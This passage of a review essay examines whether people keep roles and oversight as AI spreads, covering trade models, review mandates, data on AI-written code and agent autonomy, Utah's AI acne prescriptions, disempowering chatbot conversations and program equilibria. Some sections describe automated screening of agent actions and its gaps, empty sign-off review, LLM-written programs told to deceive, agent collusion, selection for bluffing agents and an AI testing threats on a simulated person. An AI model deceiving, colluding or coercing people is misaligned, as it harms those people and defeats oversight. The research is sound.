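
### People who trade with one another

People might also keep their roles by trading among themselves. In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) model a fixed amount of money circulating among people and AI agents. Each participant chooses what fraction of its money to spend on its own products and on everyone else's, and cares only about its long-run average benefit. The paper uses a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one, to work out where the money ends up.

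With two participants, neither will buy from the other in equilibrium unless buying at least doubles the benefit that each of them gets per dollar. Suppose there is only one dollar, and a woman gets a benefit of 5 by spending it on her own work or 8 by spending it with an AI agent. The agent always spends its money with her. If she always buys from the agent, she has the dollar half the time and averages 4 a round. If she relies on her own work, she keeps the dollar and averages 5.

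The result is starker with two powerful AI agents and two people, if either agent's products are better for every buyer than either person's. The agents have no reason to buy from people, so any money that people spend with the agents never comes back. In every equilibrium, the people trade only with each other or produce for themselves, and they get no benefit from superintelligent AI. In a numerical example from *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026), a person can get a benefit of 100 by giving her only unit of wealth to an AI agent, or 5 by giving it to another person, who will then spend it on what she produces. Trading with her neighbour matches the 100 after 20 purchases, and the trade can continue after that.

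This looks like a human-compatible equilibrium, but it depends on extreme patience and a very small community. Suppose a million people trade evenly among themselves. If one of them buys from the AI agent, she gains 95 at once. The community loses a unit of wealth that would have brought her an average of 0.000005 a round, so her losses would take 19 million rounds to equal her gain. Everyone else in the community has the same incentive to buy. Cai and colleagues suggest as a next step a model in which people value earlier benefits more than later ones.

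The model also leaves out growth and natural resources, so the two economies never compete for land or pollute each other's water.

### What could reward firms for keeping people?

Governments could require human review. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by machines, and it applies to foreign firms that serve people in the EU. Such a duty can better survive competition between countries if it depends on where a firm sells rather than where it operates.

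How large the market would have to be depends on an exporter's profit margin and the cost of oversight. Suppose a firm makes a profit of 20 on every 100 of sales before paying for oversight, which costs 5. If a fraction x of its sales are in countries that require oversight, dropping it would save 5 and lose 20x, so the firm keeps oversight if those countries account for more than a quarter of its sales. This is bx − c again, with x now representing markets instead of firms. Chassang makes a similar comparison with climate clubs, groups of countries that use access to trade to reward members for cutting emissions.

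If the firm could run separate operations, however, it would keep reviewers only for the countries that required them, and the duty would not spread to others. The duty would also do little to protect human roles in armies, which do not need access to a rival's market.

A country could reserve some roles for people by requiring proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human being. Reserving votes for people would barely slow a country's growth, so foreign competition would put little pressure on it to stop. Reserving jobs as traders or engineers would slow growth more. In either case, the credential doesn't show whether the account holder makes the decisions. If an AI system could earn $50 a day from an account reserved for people, the system's owner could pay someone $10 to put the account in their name, and both would gain.

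Some buyers might prefer to be served by people. A customer who pays extra for a human waiter will do so even if every other restaurant uses robots, so the advantage of offering human service does not depend on x. If that advantage exceeds the cost of employing people, human service can grow from a small start. It should also survive foreign competition fairly well, because a restaurant meal is hard to import. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that the preference would always last. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from the best medical AI because it lacked a human touch. Even customers who want a human waiter may not care whether a human approves the restaurant's contracts, so their preference would do more to protect service jobs than to protect human oversight.

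Liability gives firms a reason to keep checks that prevent accidents, and this reason may become stronger as oversight spreads. In negligence cases, courts often treat the usual practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care, though not as conclusive. A hospital that lets AI prescribe drugs without review therefore looks careless if nearly every other hospital has a doctor check the prescriptions. This effect is close to what b describes, and it could weaken the incentive to keep checks once oversight became rare. Courts can apply the rule to foreign firms that cause harm locally and have assets to seize, but they have less influence over foreign firms that compete with local exporters in a third country.

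Public bodies could also keep oversight regardless of its cost. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes models in which a small fraction of participants who always cooperate can stabilise cooperation among the rest. Whether a small fraction would be enough here depends on the cost of oversight. If b is 0.10 and public bodies make up a constant tenth of the economy, c must be below 0.01 for them to make oversight worthwhile for the rest.

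These measures could support one another. Proof of personhood would help customers find human services, and a duty of review would help courts decide what counts as careful. But they all become weaker if the cost of keeping people in these roles rises faster than the reward, and a country under military threat may decide it cannot keep any of them.

### Work that nobody would miss

People may keep jobs for a long time without any of these devices. Restrepo considers an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can do without. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, with or without human help, but some supplementary work may be left entirely to people because computing power is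 more valuable elsewhere.

A person's wage cannot rise above the cost of the computing power that would replace her. If an AI system could do a florist's work for $200 a day, she might keep her job at $150, but she could not earn $300. Restrepo proves that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages would still be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, people could earn more by setting up a zone without AI and working as they used to. This proof fails if the zone would have to compete with machines for land or energy, though Restrepo expects AI to make those less scarce too.

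Labour's share of income still falls towards zero. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18. On the lower figure, 8 billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of today's computers. His figures also imply that computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since 2007. At that rate, computers would match the combined capacity of those brains in about 30 years on the lower estimate and about 40 on the higher. These timings are very rough, because an AI system may need far more or far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

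In other growth models, too, work can keep its value while its share of income declines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds the assumption that physical work takes much more computing power than office work. Labour's share then stays near one half long after AI has taken over the office work, but reaches zero by year 100. In the United States, labour's share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, and *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that a further fall would raise average wages. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages also rise as labour's share falls.

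The jobs most likely to remain may give people little power. Restrepo suggests that bottleneck work may include energy, science, policing, national security and decision-making. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, literature and hospitality, but also judicial work. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that in the economy he describes "we would not be missed." A potter there could have a secure job and satisfied customers, but a strike by every potter would put little pressure on the government.

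Jobs in oversight can lose their influence too. The replicator equation tracks which firms have a human reviewer, but not what the reviewer does. Suppose every firm has to employ one, but regulators and customers cannot tell a careful review from a signature. Careful review lowers a firm's annual growth rate by 0.05, and a signature lowers it by 0.005. Firms that only want signatures would then grow from 10 to 90 per cent of the economy in about 98 years, or in about 23 if careful review lowered growth by 0.20. Because every firm would still have a reviewer, x would stay at 100 per cent throughout.

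Chassang's simulated farmers changed in a similar way. Late in the runs, many still had principles that mentioned humans or required some sharing, but they sent people very little beer. A rule can survive competition because following it no longer takes many resources, and a person's job can survive for the same reason.

Regulators could make empty review harder to hide by planting errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch. Airports already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The test would show whether a reviewer can recognise mistakes that someone has already defined. She could catch every one and still have no say in the system's goals, and her role would remain a human-compatible equilibrium under ARCHES's definition.

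## What has been observed in firms, states and culture

People hand far more work to AI than they did in 2024. Both positions predict this, so it does not favor either. The positions differ on what happens next. If human-compatible equilibria exist, replacement should level off in some roles, and firms that remove people from those roles should do worse than firms that keep them. If "Gradual Disempowerment" is right, human review should keep shrinking, and fastest where competition is strongest. Most available figures measure how much work is delegated, few measure whether people still shape the results, and no field data compares similar firms under stronger and weaker competition.

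### Code written by AI

In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of code contributions in September. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the company also reported that the average daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 figure. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. The filing does not define a contribution or give the share of Claude's code that is used without human edits.

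The 45-fold increase is better evidence about oversight than the 90 per cent figure. Suppose it took 15 minutes in 2024 to read what one engineer produced in a day. Reading 45 times as much would take more than 11 hours. Unless the code has become much easier to read, engineers must be skimming it, reading only part of it or leaving some of the review to AI. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, says the bottleneck there has also moved from writing software to reviewing it.

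Anthropic has already automated some of the checking. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that the company screened every action before an agent carried it out. The screening covered more than a billion decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. If people had spent ten seconds on each decision, the job would have taken about 17,000 full-time staff. Anthropic had 5,300 employees, so software must have done nearly all of it. Automated review also has gaps. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that when Anthropic looked back at past failures of its website, it found that a reviewer built on Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible.

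None of this has yet led to people losing their jobs at Anthropic, which had only 940 employees at the end of 2024. Whether they have lost influence depends on whether they still get the software they want, which code counts don't measure. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that engineers there now undo a third fewer changes because of bugs and other problems, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. That suggests the code works better, but it doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

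Google DeepMind measured the human contribution more directly in its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), which found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but that humans remained involved. Engineers fully delegated 7.5 per cent of code changes to agents in April and 11.9 per cent in September, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article on the report. The other 88 per cent or so in September needed a person to steer or contribute, and people checked every change before release.

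Two measurements cannot show whether the delegated share is levelling off. It will pass half in about three and a half years if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a month, or in about 16 months if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. The September figure is therefore not enough to tell whether humans will keep a lasting role.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) helps explain why people are still needed. It estimates that the share of research tasks agents could finish alone rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied by task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can also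 contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. A company that removed its researchers now would therefore do worse. But their role is stable only while the agents keep failing, and the estimated success rate doubled in seven months.

The same change is visible outside the AI companies. In September, agents opened 110 million pull requests, which are proposed changes that wait for someone to accept them, on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Agents opened more than 40 per cent of all pull requests that month, up from 17 per cent in March. The number they opened was roughly six times the March figure, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). These figures imply that people opened about 90 million requests in March and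 up to 165 million in September. People's share fell even though they were probably doing more, as with the human buyers in the earlier example, whose firms grew more slowly than automated ones. The counts do not measure how carefully anyone reviewed the requests.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to competition. Meta wanted agents to assist with 55 per cent of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Managers might set such a target because they fear their rivals or because they expect the tools to save money. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* lists figures from many companies, including about 35 per cent at the streaming service Fubo and 84 per cent at the financial company Chime. The companies did not all count in the same way, and a test of competitive selection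 needs firms that sell the same thing, which Fubo and Chime do not.

### Approving each step, or watching

Anthropic studied how closely people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026). New users let the agent act without asking for approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

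Taken together with the interruption rates, the fall in approvals suggests that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This could give them more control, since someone who has to approve hundreds of harmless steps may stop reading them, but it could also give them less if the agent makes a serious mistake while they are looking elsewhere. Interruption rates do not show which mistakes users missed, and people who kept using the tool may always have differed from those who gave up.

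These results also weaken the case that competitive pressure is why people require approval for fewer of an AI's steps. A hobbyist programmer has no rivals but may still find it tedious to approve every step. If hobbyists and employees relaxed their approval requirements at the same rate, convenience and trust would explain the change better than competition.

### Prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which physicians will check an AI system's work less and less. The system, made by Nolla Health, examines photographs of a patient's face and can prescribe one of eight creams or gels for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews each prescription for the first 100 patients before it is sent. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the prescriptions weekly, after the system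 has sent them. After that, a physician checks at least 10 per cent of prescriptions once a month.

The first two stages can rule out frequent mistakes but not rare ones. If the physicians found no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 cases without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. If the system later wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month, ten of them seriously wrong, a physician who checked a random 100 each month would find one on average, and would find none in about a third of months.

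Utah has kept other safeguards. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the pilot accepts only adults with mild or moderate acne, and Nolla must report harmful effects within 24 hours and disclose how often physicians agree with the system. The permission expires after a year unless the state renews it, so officials still decide whether the system may operate, even though individual patients may get less human attention.

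Competition between states is a possible cause, but Utah's officials gave other reasons. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, mentioned a shortage of workers, long waits and high prices, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The app costs about $5 a month, plus around $50 a month for custom-mixed medicines, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Dermatologists might come under competitive pressure if the app spread, but the state had to set aside its licensing law before the app could compete with them.

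Other states may copy Utah. HIT Consultant (2026) reported that Arizona, Texas and Wyoming were developing schemes similar to an earlier Utah programme, in which AI renews existing prescriptions, and could use Utah's data. This could be a sign of competition, but states also copy policies that succeed. Timing would help to distinguish the two, because a state that waited for Utah's results would probably be learning from them, whereas rushing ahead would suggest more worry about losing companies.

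Resistance has also had some effect. Utah's medical licensing board protested that the state had not consulted it about the earlier programme, run by the company Doctronic, and warned that the programme put residents at risk. The state kept the programme but removed two drugs from its list. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Competitors did not displace the objectors, who gained a role in the next pilot. This counts only slightly against Kulveit and colleagues' claim about resisters, because it happened before anyone had come to depend on the systems.

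### Freelance projects and young workers

AI can displace people only from work that it can do well enough. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

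An increase of this size can change whether a sensible client tries an AI agent first. Suppose a freelancer charges $500, and trying an agent costs $50, including the time it takes to judge the result. If the agent has a 2.5 per cent chance of success, a client who tries it and hires the freelancer when it fails will pay $537.50 on average, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. With a 41.3 per cent chance, the average falls to $343.50. The break-even point is 10 per cent. The index measures what agents can do, not how many clients have switched. In this example, freelancers lose work but people still do the reviewing, since the client judges every result.

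Employment data give mixed evidence on whether employers have acted on such gains. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it saw no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

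The Canadian result shows why a comparison group matters. If hiring fell by 15 per cent in exposed jobs and by 12 per cent in the others, a weak economy might explain most of the decline, leaving only three percentage points that AI could explain. Even that difference could have another cause, for instance if technology companies overhired in 2021 and exposed jobs were concentrated in those companies. The French finding suggests that employers adjust first by not hiring, which would affect young people long before it reduced total employment.

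Kulveit and colleagues would expect employment to fall more widely later, whereas the decline would stop if humans had a lasting role. None of the three studies covers enough time to show which is happening. They also provide little evidence about present oversight, since 22-year-olds seldom supervise anything important. The risk to oversight comes later, if firms that hire no juniors run short of experienced reviewers, as in the earlier example of hospitals that stopped training radiologists.

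### What the United States and China wrote down

States have fewer measurable outcomes than firms, and their most important decisions are often secret. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China said more broadly that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

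The difference between the two phrases matters because people can be involved and still have almost nothing to decide, as in Critch's story of automatic retaliation. A rule that gave people time to investigate and the authority to refuse would protect much more than one that only required their presence. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment, which the White House put in writing, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

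Bessent's statement is some evidence that both governments see a reason to keep people involved, but it does not show that either has changed how its forces work. Each country would also find it hard to check the other's compliance, because a general can remove a human step from a targeting system by changing its software, and satellites cannot detect that. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, such promises will weaken when speed brings a military advantage. Supporters of human-compatible equilibria could reply that neither country wants an accidental war, so both would gain from a rule they could verify. The public record cannot settle this without more evidence, such as how long operators have to decide and how often they reject a recommended strike.

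### Conversations with AI

People can also lose influence over their own decisions. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, looks for this in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered if her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest on a four-level scale for their potential to cause each problem. The stronger model's grades were within one level of human graders' more than 95 per cent of the time.

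Severe cases were rare. The most common were conversations that could seriously distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a belief that the government was following them. These made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

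Sharma and colleagues could detect actual harm, as opposed to potential harm, only when the user revealed it. They found signs that users had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In 0.018 per cent, users had taken actions that did not fit their values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and regretting it at once. These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so. They are still the most direct evidence in any of this research that people have lost influence, though over their own lives rather than over a market or a government.

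The trend is less certain. Among conversations on which users chose to give feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have changed, different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Because the study covers only one company's product, it cannot show whether people make worse decisions with AI than without it.

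Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that they like such answers. If a company trained its models to earn approval, or if users moved to whichever assistant they liked best, competition could favour assistants that weaken people's judgment. The study did not test whether companies gain customers when their assistants give more of these answers.

### Would AI buyers pass over people?

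Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI Bias*, tested a different way in which markets might come to disadvantage people. Their experiment resembled studies of job discrimination in which employers receive similar applications under different names. They asked language models to choose between two consumer products, two academic papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently tended to choose the one described by a language model.

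The researchers also asked a small group of people to choose, because the AI might have written better descriptions. People favoured the AI's descriptions less than the models did, especially for products. This suggests that the models were responding to something other than quality as people judge it. Kulveit co-wrote the study, and the result supports a step in his wider argument by suggesting that AI buyers could pass over people for reasons unrelated to the goods.

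Even a modest preference for AI-written text could matter to a seller. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle to AI buyers, and the buyers choose the shop with the AI-written description 60 per cent of the time. The owner who writes her own descriptions gets 40 sales in every 100 instead of 50. She can win back the ten lost sales by letting AI write for her, much as Alice in ARCHES gave up writing her blog.

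This finding comes closer than the others to isolating a competitive disadvantage, because the experiment varied who wrote the description. But the models spent no real money, and no shop gained or lost customers. Laurito and colleagues tested models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now several generations old. A buyer could also tell its AI agent to ignore style and compare specifications, which might weaken the effect.

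### How to test for competitive pressure

Executives often describe the race between AI companies as a constraint. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged slower development but disagreed about how to achieve it (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, promised to keep human oversight and also called being at the frontier "priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Such remarks fit the claim that competition forces companies to hurry, but they would also fit if executives wanted to move fast anyway.

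Laws that require human review offer better evidence. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed professional, rather than an algorithm alone, to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before a health insurer refuses it on those grounds. Researchers could measure what review costs and how many refusals it changes by comparing insurers there with similar ones in states without such a rule, before and after the law took effect. The comparison would reveal little about competition, because the law binds every insurer in the Californian market, so none can win customers by dropping the review.

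A better study would vary both the review mandate and the number of rivals. Utah's programme shows that this is legally possible. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office and the agency that regulates an industry can jointly adjust the rules for a single product for a limited, supervised period. Several states could do this for online prescription renewals in many separate local markets. A lottery would decide whether each market had one licensed company or five, and which companies had to have a clinician review every renewal. All the companies would use the same AI system, and the exempt ones could keep or drop review.

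The key comparison would be between exempt companies with four rivals and exempt companies with none. Companies without rivals also save money by dropping review, so their behaviour would show how far cost and convenience explain the change. If 40 per cent of companies without rivals and 60 per cent of those with four rivals dropped review within a year, competition would account for the extra 20 percentage points. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 95 companies in each group, and more if rivals in the same market copied one another.

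The markets with five companies could also provide the first estimates of b and c, the reward for oversight and its cost in the earlier replicator equation. One company in five would have to keep review in some of these markets, and four in five in others. Suppose the exempt companies all dropped it. If companies with review grew three percentage points a year more slowly than their rivals in the first kind of market, and three points faster in the second, b would be 0.10 and c 0.05, as in the earlier example with a threshold of one half. If companies with review fell behind by the same amount in both, b would be zero, and only a mandate or a lower cost could keep review from disappearing.

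Growth is harder to measure than a decision to drop review. If companies' annual growth rates typically differed by 20 percentage points from the average, a study would need about 700 companies in each group to detect a three-point gap in a single year. Following the same companies for longer would reduce that number. Researchers would also have to distinguish careful review from routine sign-off by planting errors among the renewals, as airports do with baggage scans, and recording how often a clinician's objection changed what the patient received.

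## What research on equilibria has produced since 2020

Critch and Krueger ended their list of research directions with the "stack overflow resistant human-compatible program equilibrium" described earlier. Researchers have since learned a good deal about how programs that reason about each other reach decisions, but apparently nobody has included a model of a person among those programs.

### Programs that search for proofs

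Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that search for proofs about each other. One program, DUPOC, works like FairBot and defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Another, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If CUPOD can search only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because ten characters are too few to prove that the program will defect. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

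If the limit is high enough, two CUPODs defect against each other, for the same reason that two DUPOCs cooperate. This happens even though CUPOD looks like the friendlier design, since it cooperates by default. Under the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, two DUPOCs get 2 each and two CUPODs get 1 each.

Another of their programs comes closer to what ARCHES called for, because it makes some choices at random. It looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When two such programs play each other, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90 per cent if q is 95 per cent. The program has the right logical structure, but it does not model any real person.

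People appear in the paper only as members of institutions. Suppose two companies each have a policy of cooperating once they know the other will, and each lets the other inspect its rules and interview its staff. Critch and colleagues suggest that the companies could then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate, and that signing it would be enough to make the prediction true, without a contract. They also warn that two companies that cooperate mainly because they know little about each other might stop once each lets the other inspect it. The theorems are about programs, so it is a conjecture that companies would behave this way.

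The paper lists ten open problems, one of which asks what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* answered this question in 2026. It uses a proof system that treats the symbols for cooperation and defection alike, so swapping the symbols turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate, which gives DUPOC a payoff of 3 and CUPOD a payoff of 0.

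They also found a mistake in the 2022 paper, which describes a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". In the answer to an exercise, the paper states that this program and one that always cooperates will both cooperate. In fact, although the first program was designed to protect itself, it defects against this harmless partner if its limit is high enough. A conditional is true in logic whenever its "if" part is false, so a proof that the program will defect would also prove the conditional. Finding that proof therefore makes the program defect.

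### Programs that run each other

Proofs are of little use if the other program is a large neural network, because nobody knows how to prove much about what it will do. A program can instead run a copy of the other program, but two programs that do this can run each other forever. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simple solution, a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the opponent's action.

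If that probability is 5 per cent and two such programs meet, the chain averages 20 runs and ends when one cooperates without looking. Each earlier program then copies that choice, so both players cooperate. A player who switched to a program that always defects would meet cooperation 5 per cent of the time and average 1.1, below the 2 that each player receives when both cooperate.

This fails with three players. Each program has two opponents to run, so each run leads to an average of 1.9 more, which makes about 600 runs at the tenth level. Cooper and colleagues solved the problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many levels remain, and every copy receives a shortened version, so all the branches end together. They proved that such programs can sustain any combination of payoffs the players could reach together,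 as long as every player gets more than the minimum the others could hold her to. Without the shared sequence, some of these combinations cannot be sustained.

Although all the players in these games are programs, running a program is a better starting point than proof for what ARCHES proposed, because a researcher could run a model of a person without being able to prove anything about it. Running such a model could also hurt the person. According to a summary in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the ability to simulate others can produce cooperation where distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also make everyone worse off by enabling new threats. For example, a supplier's AI system with a good model of a shopkeeper could test a thousand threats on the model and send her the one that worked.

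### Programs written by language models

Before language models, programs could make little sense of code written by strangers. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed language models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 84 per cent of the time, even after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string.

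They then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play ten-round matches. After each match, the model could read the opposing program and rewrite its own. They told some copies only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. They used the average scores to work out which type would spread through a population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative players and populations of deceivers were both stable. In a harder game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can take the other player's coins, the copies told only to maximise their score displaced both.

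Reading code contributed less to the cooperation than the set-up suggests. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match, then relied increasingly on how earlier matches had gone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple rules that repay cooperation with cooperation. Game theorists have known for decades that such rules work when players meet repeatedly, and people can follow them because they don't require access to anyone's source code. Every player was a copy of the same model, so the experiment is also weak evidence of how a person would fare.

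Glass replaced code with ordinary prose. One player has 60 units and either keeps them all or gives half to the other player. A language model reads both players' written strategies and decides which choice the first player's strategy implies. Extra units are worth less to a player who already has more, so keeping the second 30 units gains a player only about a fifth as much as receiving 30 would. Of nine strategies, the most successful was to share only with players who would share in return, and the least successful was to keep everything. When both players follow the winning strategy, both sharing and both keeping everything are equally consistent with it. The model chose sharing, so the result depends partly on which model is the judge.

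Glass also simulated players who share with everyone. Under strong selection, they died out in about 80 per cent of random starting populations because other players punished them for supporting exploiters. In the other 20 per cent, they survived because they were protected by players who treated each opponent as that opponent would treat someone who always shares. This is the closest these experiments come to showing how a weaker party could survive. People who cannot inspect the machines they deal with may resemble the players who share with everyone. If so, this result suggests that their survival would depend on whether protectors were common enough at the start.

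Glass points out that people could enter the tournament, because the strategies are written in prose. But they would only be writing instructions for a machine to carry out. The game gives them no reason to write the instructions themselves, and like Alice with her blog, they might do better by asking a language model.

### The missing person

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web found no work that builds the equilibrium ARCHES proposed. The searches covered human-compatible program equilibria, people modelled as probabilistic programs, and roles that give no one an incentive to replace a person, and only ARCHES itself matched. This is limited evidence, because four searches could easily miss a thesis or work that uses different terms. But it is consistent with Critch's 2022 paper, where none of the ten open problems involves a person or a model of one.

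In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had people play games against machines that adapted to them. One of their algorithms could steer play to the best outcome for the machine, even though the people were responding as well as they could to what they saw. The equilibrium was in how people and machines behaved, and nobody had the option of replacing the person. The study also shows that a person can remain in a stable interaction while the machine determines its outcome.

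Critch ran Encultured AI, which Tech Policy Press' *Andrew Critch* describes as a small video game company focused on AI. Its plans could have supplied human players. *Encultured AI, Part 2* proposes attracting many people to a platform for testing the safety of AI systems, because testing whether a system can align its values with another agent's is especially interesting if that agent is human. Data from these tests could show how well a model of a person predicts that person's behavior when they interact with a machine.

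A theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* suggests that even a good model of a person might not be enough. If both players can change what they do without changing anything the other can observe, then letting programs examine each other adds no equilibria to those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same is true if only one player can do this. A person whose partner sees only a model of her can do it, because she can act differently from what the model predicts.

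Repeated dealings, penalties for cheating or a model that learns from her latest choices could each restore cooperation. But these remedies work as ordinary contracts and reputations do, by making her later behaviour count, so it is unclear how much program equilibrium would add.

### Economies of AI agents

Other researchers have looked at AI agents in markets and organisations rather than in two-player games. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete or check each other may collude. It also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, including selection pressures, by which training and competition can favour agents with harmful traits. For example, a company that keeps retiring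 its lowest-earning negotiating agents may end up with the ones that bluff.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) adds that people who restrict harmful systems may favour systems that only appear to benefit them. In both works, selection acts on the traits of AI systems. Competition can remove people from their roles even when every agent is honest and well coordinated. None of the three failures that Hammond and colleagues describe covers that case.

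In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) ask how people could design markets for AI agents instead of letting these markets emerge unplanned. One proposal is an auction in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency. Suppose a clinic auctions its early-morning appointments, and a banker and a cleaner each have an agent with 100 credits for the month. The cleaner works afternoons and strongly prefers a morning slot, so her agent bids 60. The banker mildly prefers mornings, so his agent bids 30. The cleaner gets the appointment even though the banker earns ten times as much.

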